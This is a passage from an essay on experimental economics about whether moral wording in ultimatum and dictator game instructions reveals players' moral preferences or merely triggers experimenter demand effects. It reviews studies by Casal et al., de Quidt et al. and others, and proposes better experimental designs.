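Besides changing the words or comparing the players, an experimenter can put something morally objectionable into the offer itself, which lets responders judge it without help from the instructions. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Role of Morals in Three-Player Ultimatum Games*, Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia (2018) let proposers enlarge the pie at the expense of a charity, Doctors Without Borders. For each pair of players in Siena, the experimenters set aside a €5 donation, and the proposer could add any part of it to his own €9 before offering the responder either €1 or €5.

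Some responders learned how much the proposer had taken and others didn't. A refusal left both players with nothing and, in these two versions, did not help the charity.

| Offers accepted | Responder not told, proposer took €5 | Responder told he took nothing | Responder told he took €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 50% | 56% | 8% |
| €5 | 94% | 88% | 53% |

Nearly half of the responders who knew that the whole donation had gone to the proposer rejected €5, while almost nobody without that information did. These proportions are rough because each responder judged the offers of every proposer in the session, but the fall in acceptance is larger than any label has produced among ultimatum responders.

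Some of the refusals may have nothing to do with the charity. A proposer who takes nothing and offers €5 keeps €4, while one who takes €5 and makes the same offer keeps €9. A responder who knows about the taking knows that she would get €4 less than the proposer. But by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she would refuse only if her α were above 1.25, which they assumed was true of 10% of people. Inequality of that size shouldn't lead 47% to refuse, so the source of the money probably mattered too.

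In a third version, a refusal returned the donation to the charity, and responders refused €5 offers even more often. Casal and colleagues then ran a second study to separate the motives, with 114 new people and four games that each left only one reason to refuse. Responders refused most often when refusing gave the charity its money back or removed an inequality between the players. They refused significantly less often when refusing only punished the proposer for taking the money, or only let them avoid being complicit.

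In the game that tested clean hands, as in the impunity game, the proposer kept his share whatever the responder did. Few responders gave up €7.50 to avoid sharing in money taken from sick people. Responders in the online impunity game had much less to object to, so it is harder to believe that their higher minimums came from a deep reluctance to take part in an unfair deal. They also had at most a few pence to lose, and a stronger hint about what they were supposed to be thinking of.

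## Does moral wording reveal preferences or prime them?

The suspicion that players were only taking a hint applies beyond the impunity game. A critic can raise it against every experiment in which moral wording changed what people did. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. A choice reveals a person's preference only if the experimenter has given no hint of the answer.
2. An experimenter who uses moral wording gives such a hint.
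3. So a change in behaviour under moral wording shows compliance with the experimenter, not a preference.

On this view, moral wording only primes people, bringing to mind an idea that they act on for the moment. An experimenter who asks proposers to do what is morally right and then sees higher offers has learned that people respond to suggestion, but not whether they care about doing right.

### Two kinds of hint

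Economists call the problem an experimenter demand effect. *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) defines it as a change in behaviour due to "cues about what constitutes appropriate behavior". The cause may be social, as when participants feel pressure from the experimenter, or purely cognitive, as when they are unsure what the task is about and use the wording to work it out.

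*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) uses "experimenter demand" more narrowly, to mean that participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. The paper treats the wish to do what looks moral or respectable as separate, because it may have nothing to do with the researcher's hypothesis.

A proposer who reads "please decide according to what you think is morally right" could take either kind of hint from it. He might think the researchers want to show that this wording raises offers, and offer 5 to help them. Or he might conclude that a decent person in this situation offers 5. The two hints can also conflict. If he suspects the researchers want to expose hypocrisy, he may guess that they hope for low offers and still take the sentence to mean that a low offer is wrong.

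Participants' guesses about the hypothesis are an artefact of the experiment, since there is no hypothesis to confirm outside it. Cues about proper conduct, however, are part of ordinary life, where people get them from parents, colleagues and notices on walls. A researcher who wants to know how people respond to moral talk should therefore not try to remove these cues. De Quidt and his co-authors make a similar point about work. Employees may respond to a bonus partly because of what their employer seems to want, and for some research questions that effect is part of what is being studied.

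Hints don't always spoil an experiment. Zizzo argues that they are usually a problem only when they push people in the direction that the experimenter's theory predicts. De Quidt and his co-authors give an invented example. A dictator with $10 would give $4 whether or not the recipient knew about the game. When the recipient knows, he guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, he guesses that she wants selfishness and gives nothing. She reports that the recipient's knowledge raises gifts by $5, and the true effect is zero. In general,

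observed effect = true effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the comparison group

Random assignment doesn't remove a difference in demand effects between groups, because the treatment itself produces it. But the two effects cancel if they are equal.

The same subtraction helps with the online experiment on the moral instruction. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara predicted that the instruction would matter more in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. Each player saw only one of the games, so hardly anyone could have guessed that prediction. If the instruction put the same pressure on players in both games to please the experimenter, that pressure can't explain the difference they found between the games. But the pressure may have differed, because a responder who demands half to please the experimenter risks only her own pennies in the impunity game, while in the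 ultimatum game she also risks the proposer's.

### Must a choice be free of hints to reveal a preference?

Economists infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes an apple when she could have had an orange reveals that she prefers the apple, even if someone recommended it. Likewise, a responder who gives up 3 euros after a hint must want something else more, even if it is only the experimenter's approval. A choice made after a hint therefore still reveals a preference, though the hint may change which one, so the first premise is false if read literally.

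Steven Levitt and John List described the problem in a similar way in an influential 2007 article on what laboratory games reveal about the real world. In their model, a person cares about money and also about the moral cost or benefit of an act, which depends on social norms and how closely other people are watching. Participants in a laboratory know that somebody is recording and studying their choices, so morality is likely to weigh more there than in a market. A player who gives more under scrutiny is acting on something he cares about, but it would be a mistake to expect him to give as much when nobody is looking.

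The evidence on scrutiny is mixed. De Quidt and his co-authors compared five dictator experiments. Four varied whether the experimenter could tell who had given what, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average. However, the effects Hoffman and her co-authors found were much larger than the others, and Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder found little effect. George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that dictators' response to the secrecy in Hoffman's experiment could itself be a demand effect. Elaborate arrangements for hiding a gift may well lead dictators to think the experimenter expects them to keep the money.

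The premise also assumes that a choice made without hints reveals a preference. Amartya Sen disputed this in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if another person's welfare affects her own, so helping makes her feel better off. She acts from commitment if she does what she thinks is right while expecting to be worse off for it.

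Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, because politeness required it, even though he wanted the large one.

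A dictator who gives away 5 of his 10 euros may be in the same position as the first boy, even if no experimenter has hinted at anything. So the argument against moral wording depends on what "preference" means. If it means whatever would leave a person better off in her own judgment, then a responder who refuses 2 euros on principle doesn't reveal a preference, even when the instructions contain no moral wording. If it means anything she will give up money for, then a player who follows a hint may reveal one. Economists who write about moral preferences use this wider sense, meaning a willingness to pay for doing what one thinks is right. They need to know whether the player who followed the hint thought the act was right or only thought that someone wanted it.

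### Does every wording contain a hint?

Some moral wording plainly suggests which choice to make. In the trade-off game, an experimenter can call either split the fair or generous one, and Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara say these labels are "designed to elicit an experimenter demand effect". Similarly, a dictator who reads that he may "steal" 50 cents can easily guess which choice looks bad.

The moral instruction is less direct, because it leaves players to decide what is right. It still comes close to specifying an offer when nearly everyone thinks half is right. Where people disagree about what is right, it can't steer them all toward the same choice. Kurschilgen's dictators had to weigh equality against total income, and their choices moved further apart after a question about morality. A shared guess about what the experimenter wanted would more likely have brought their choices closer together.

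Defenders of moral wording often reply that no wording is neutral. Researchers had treated both "reject" and "reduce" as neutral terms, yet in experiments by Eriksson and colleagues, responders refused less often when refusing was described as reducing the proposer's payoff than when it was described as rejecting the offer. The team concluded that striving for neutral language is not worthwhile, and that researchers might as well choose a description on purpose. In 2014, Christoph Engel and David Rand also questioned what a "clean" experiment means, since players who get no context supply their own.

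This reply answers the objection that the neutral baseline shows what people really want and moral wording distorts it. It doesn't answer the more careful objection that, even if all wordings contain hints, some hints are much stronger than others. Reading "be fair" would give a responder some idea of what the researchers hope she will do. "Reject" might only make her think of haggling over a used car, which could still affect her answer.

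The objection applies to self-interested wording too. In the instructions for a 1985 bargaining experiment, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton told players that they would be doing the experimenters a favour if they "simply set out to maximize your winnings". Critics later objected that this invited selfish play. In 2018, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström deliberately used similar language to switch off players' concern for each other in a study of communication. Anyone who dismisses generous offers after a moral instruction as compliance also has to dismiss greedy offers after a self-interested one.

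### Telling players what the researcher wants

Since researchers can't observe hidden hints, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth gave participants explicit ones and measured the response. Their seven online experiments, with about 19,000 people, covered 11 standard tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games with a dollar to divide. Some participants read a weak cue that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give more, or less, "than they normally would". Others read a strong cue that began "You will do us a favor if you" and asked them to give more, or less.

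The bound is the distance between the average choices under the two opposite cues. The method assumes that people don't do the reverse of what the researcher wants, and that any hint in the ordinary instructions is weaker than the explicit cues. If both assumptions hold, the average choice people would make without any demand effect lies between the two averages.

| Average choice, as a share of $1 | Weak cue: less | Weak cue: more | Strong cue: less | Strong cue: more |
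|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 31.8% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 43.4% |
| Proposer's offer | 44.3% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| Responder's minimum | 36.2% | 41.3% | 33.7% | 47.4% |

Across all 11 tasks, the weak cues moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations from one extreme to the other, and the strong cues by about 0.6. The weak cues hardly changed proposers' offers, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Dictators and responders were among those most affected.

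The first assumption held up well. In one of the experiments, 999 people played the dictator game or an investment game twice, with the strong cue only in the second round. About 65% moved in the direction the researchers asked for, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the opposite way.

The bounds can also show how much of a treatment's effect might be due to demand. In the worst case, hidden hints have pushed the treated group up and the comparison group down. The smallest plausible effect is the treated group's average when told to give less, minus the comparison group's average when told to give more. In a test by de Quidt and his co-authors, paying people for a dull typing task raised their effort by 0.69 standard deviations. The range was 0.67 to 0.75 with weak cues and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones, so the effect of pay stayed positive in both cases.

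Nobody seems to have done this for a moral instruction, but the widths in the table allow a rough calculation. The instruction raised responders' minimums in the impunity game by about 8 points. Weak cues moved ultimatum responders by 5 points, so if impunity responders are equally sensitive, a weak cue would leave at least 3 points unexplained. Impunity offers rose by 6 points, about as much as weak cues moved dictators, who also face no risk from refusal. A weak cue could therefore account for the whole rise in offers. Strong cues moved ultimatum responders and dictators by more than the moral instruction moved impunity responders and proposers.

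De Quidt and his co-authors think the width given by the weak cues is enough for most studies, since a researcher who states her expectation reveals more than she would by accident. The moral instruction may be an exception, because it opens with "please" and asks people to do something, which is more like asking for a favour than stating a hypothesis. Strong and weak cues shifted participants' reported beliefs about the study's purpose about equally, but the strong cues changed behaviour far more, apparently because people do little about a researcher's expectations until she asks them to.

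Participants were also willing to pay to please the researcher, at least in small amounts. On the typing task, the estimates imply that they valued doing so about as much as an extra 0.2 cents for every 100 points, on top of the 1 cent they earned. A typical participant scored about 1,900 points, so pleasing the researcher was worth roughly 4 cents to them. The estimate is imprecise, but players in the online bargaining games rarely had more than 5 pence to lose by obeying the moral instruction, so the wish to please could have been enough to make them obey.

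### Recent evidence on demand effects

Later studies have mostly been reassuring. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether an unscrupulous researcher could create or destroy a result by using the favour sentence in one group and its opposite in the other. Of their 236 students in Pittsburgh, 156 saw one of the two sentences printed in red and heard a recording of it, and the other 80 got neither sentence.

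One of their tests concerned a well-known bias in how people value gambles. The students valued a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 at $1.87, although it is worth $1 on average, and a nine-in-ten chance at $6.33, although it is worth $9. When the researchers asked for lower valuations of the first gamble and higher valuations of the second, the students still overvalued the first by $0.74 and undervalued the second by $2.89. None of the effects the researchers expected from earlier research disappeared or reversed, among the students or in larger online samples. But they could produce a false effect online where the true effect was close to zero.

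For moral wording, this suggests that ordinary demand effects alone are unlikely to explain the large effects of labels in the trade-off game and of the word "steal". They are a more plausible explanation for the small changes. The rise in equal offers in the online ultimatum game, for example, could come from participants' slight willingness to please the experimenter.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, including a dictator game, with 2,254 people on Prolific and told some of them the hypothesis. Participants' beliefs about the hypothesis shifted, but their behaviour did not. Dictators in the 2019 study had responded even to the weak cue, giving 38.2% when told the researchers expected more and 31.3% when they read no cue, so the question remains open. *A meta-analysis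 of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers had deliberately revealed a hypothesis. On average, people moved slightly towards it, by 0.21 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.31), but the effects varied widely between studies.

Almost all of this evidence concerns hints about what the researcher hopes to find. It limits how much of the effect of moral wording can come from players trying to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. It is much less informative about players who take the wording as guidance on how a decent person behaves, and moral wording most obviously provides that kind of guidance.

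### Is taking a moral hint a sign of morality?

Capraro counts even a demand effect in the trade-off game as sensitivity to norms. If that is right, the argument against moral wording fails at its last step, because compliance doesn't rule out a moral preference. Someone who chooses an option because it is called "nice" has shown the trait that the game is meant to measure.

The moral-preference hypothesis can be refuted, though label effects alone may not be able to do it. They would count as support whether people follow the label because they want to do right or because they think the experimenter wants them to. But Capraro's own experiment looked for moral preferences in an ultimatum game without labels and found little sign of them. Even if that test was flawed, it shows that evidence can count against the hypothesis.

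The reply does make it impossible to test the claim that people who follow labels are moral rather than merely obliging. Some people are merely obliging. De Quidt and his co-authors' favour sentence moved the share of their money that people put into a risky investment from 37% to 55%, and no one has a duty to invest more or less in an imaginary project. If susceptibility to any cue counted as norm-sensitivity, these investment choices would count as moral preferences. One could say that helping a researcher who asks politely is itself a norm, but then the term would cover almost any cooperative behaviour and explain very little.

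The same study gives some support to a narrower version of Capraro's reply. With no cue, dictators gave 28.2% of their money. The request to give more raised this by 15 points, while the request to give less lowered it by only 3. In the investment game, the two requests had nearly equal effects, 8 points up and 9 points down. Dictators seem to have been much more willing to comply when the request was also the decent thing to do. Some of the asymmetry probably arises because a dictator who already gives nothing can't give less. But if the asymmetry also appears in a game without such a floor, then a hint about generosity has more effect when it agrees with what people already believe.

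A direct test would measure how obliging each person is in a task without moral content, then check whether the obliging people are the ones who follow moral labels. Tsutsui and Zizzo tried such a measure in 2014. They told participants it would be nice if some of them chose certain lotteries that were plainly worse than others on the list, and recorded who did. According to Winichakul and colleagues, this measure did not predict participants' other decisions. A similar null result for the trade-off game would strengthen Capraro's reading considerably.

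In a 2021 experiment that Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara cite, Capraro and other colleagues found that labels in the trade-off game had consistent effects whether people chose in public or in private. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara take this as a sign that players have internalized the norm. The result does count against the idea that players choose the option with the good name to impress an audience. But someone choosing in private can still take a cue from the instructions, and she still knows that a researcher wrote them and will read her answers.

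Dictators who had answered a moral question went on to give more in a second game that didn't include one. This carry-over means they weren't simply obeying a sentence on the screen. But the second game came minutes later in the same study, so they may still have been acting on a guess about what the researcher wanted, or trying to be consistent with what they had just said or given. If the effect lasted into a game that seemed to come from a different researcher a week later, hints about the hypothesis would be a poor explanation. Even then, the experiment couldn't distinguish a preference that the question had uncovered from one it had created. If the effect faded, that wouldn't prove they had merely been complying, since people also forget sincere resolutions.

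### Designing a better test

The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that bounding works well when doubts remain. Moral wording is a harder case than most because the cue is also the treatment. Still, a researcher could take several steps that no experiment on moral wording in the ultimatum game has yet combined.

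A researcher could test whether moral wording reveals preferences or primes them by asking the same people for moral judgements and paid choices in separate sessions. Capraro asked different people for each, which kept one question from influencing the other but made it impossible to compare a person's judgement with their own behaviour. Rustichini and Villeval asked the same students for both, at least a week apart. Using their design, the researcher could give half of the players a moral instruction in the later session. If the instruction brings out each person's own convictions, a proposer who said that 4 was the right offer should move towards 4, and one who said 3 should move towards 3, even if he would otherwise have offered 5 for safety. If it works as a hint, both should move towards 5, which most people consider proper. The test needs a game in which opinions differ, so a pie that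 one player has partly earned would work better than a windfall.

If participants have to both judge and choose in one session, a researcher could randomise the order. Judging first may influence the choice, an effect that Capraro and his colleagues deliberately produced with their moral questions, while a judgement made afterwards may be a way to excuse the choice. Comparing the two orders shows how large each influence is. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara randomised whether people played first as proposer or as responder, and in their first study found little and inconsistent evidence that it mattered. That result does not show whether the order of judging and choosing matters.

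To distinguish guesses about the hypothesis from cues about proper conduct, an experimenter could ask players after the game what they thought the researchers hoped to find and what they thought most people would consider right. If a moral instruction raises offers only among players who guessed the hypothesis, the result is suspect. The answers are imperfect evidence because they may also be subject to a demand effect, as de Quidt and his co-authors admit about their own questions.

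Demand cues are easy to add. The researcher can repeat the game at the end of the session with a weak or strong cue, and de Quidt and his co-authors found that this gave nearly the same bounds as using separate groups. She should use cues in both directions, with and without the moral instruction, because the worst case for the instruction compares a moral group told to offer less with a baseline group told to offer more. The cues must also be true, or participants will learn to disbelieve them. The weak cue therefore refers to people "who are shown these instructions", because the researchers really did expect those people to respond to it. Zizzo recommends a gentler precaution called non-deceptive obfuscation, in which the researcher hides the study's purpose without lying about it, for instance by placing the game among unrelated tasks.

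Finally, she could test the moral instruction and a self-interested one in the same experiment, using the same grammar for both and adding a neutral baseline. One group might read "please decide according to what you think is morally right" and another "please decide according to what is best for you". If players simply do as they are told, the two instructions should shift their choices in opposite directions by similar amounts, wherever there is room to shift. If people respond to a hint only when it matches something they already care about, the two effects should differ, especially among people whose earlier judgements clearly favoured one side. Responders would be more informative than proposers because a selfish responder should accept 1 euro out of 10 and a principled one might insist on 5, so neither instruction would be limited by the ceiling that kept proposers' offers near half.
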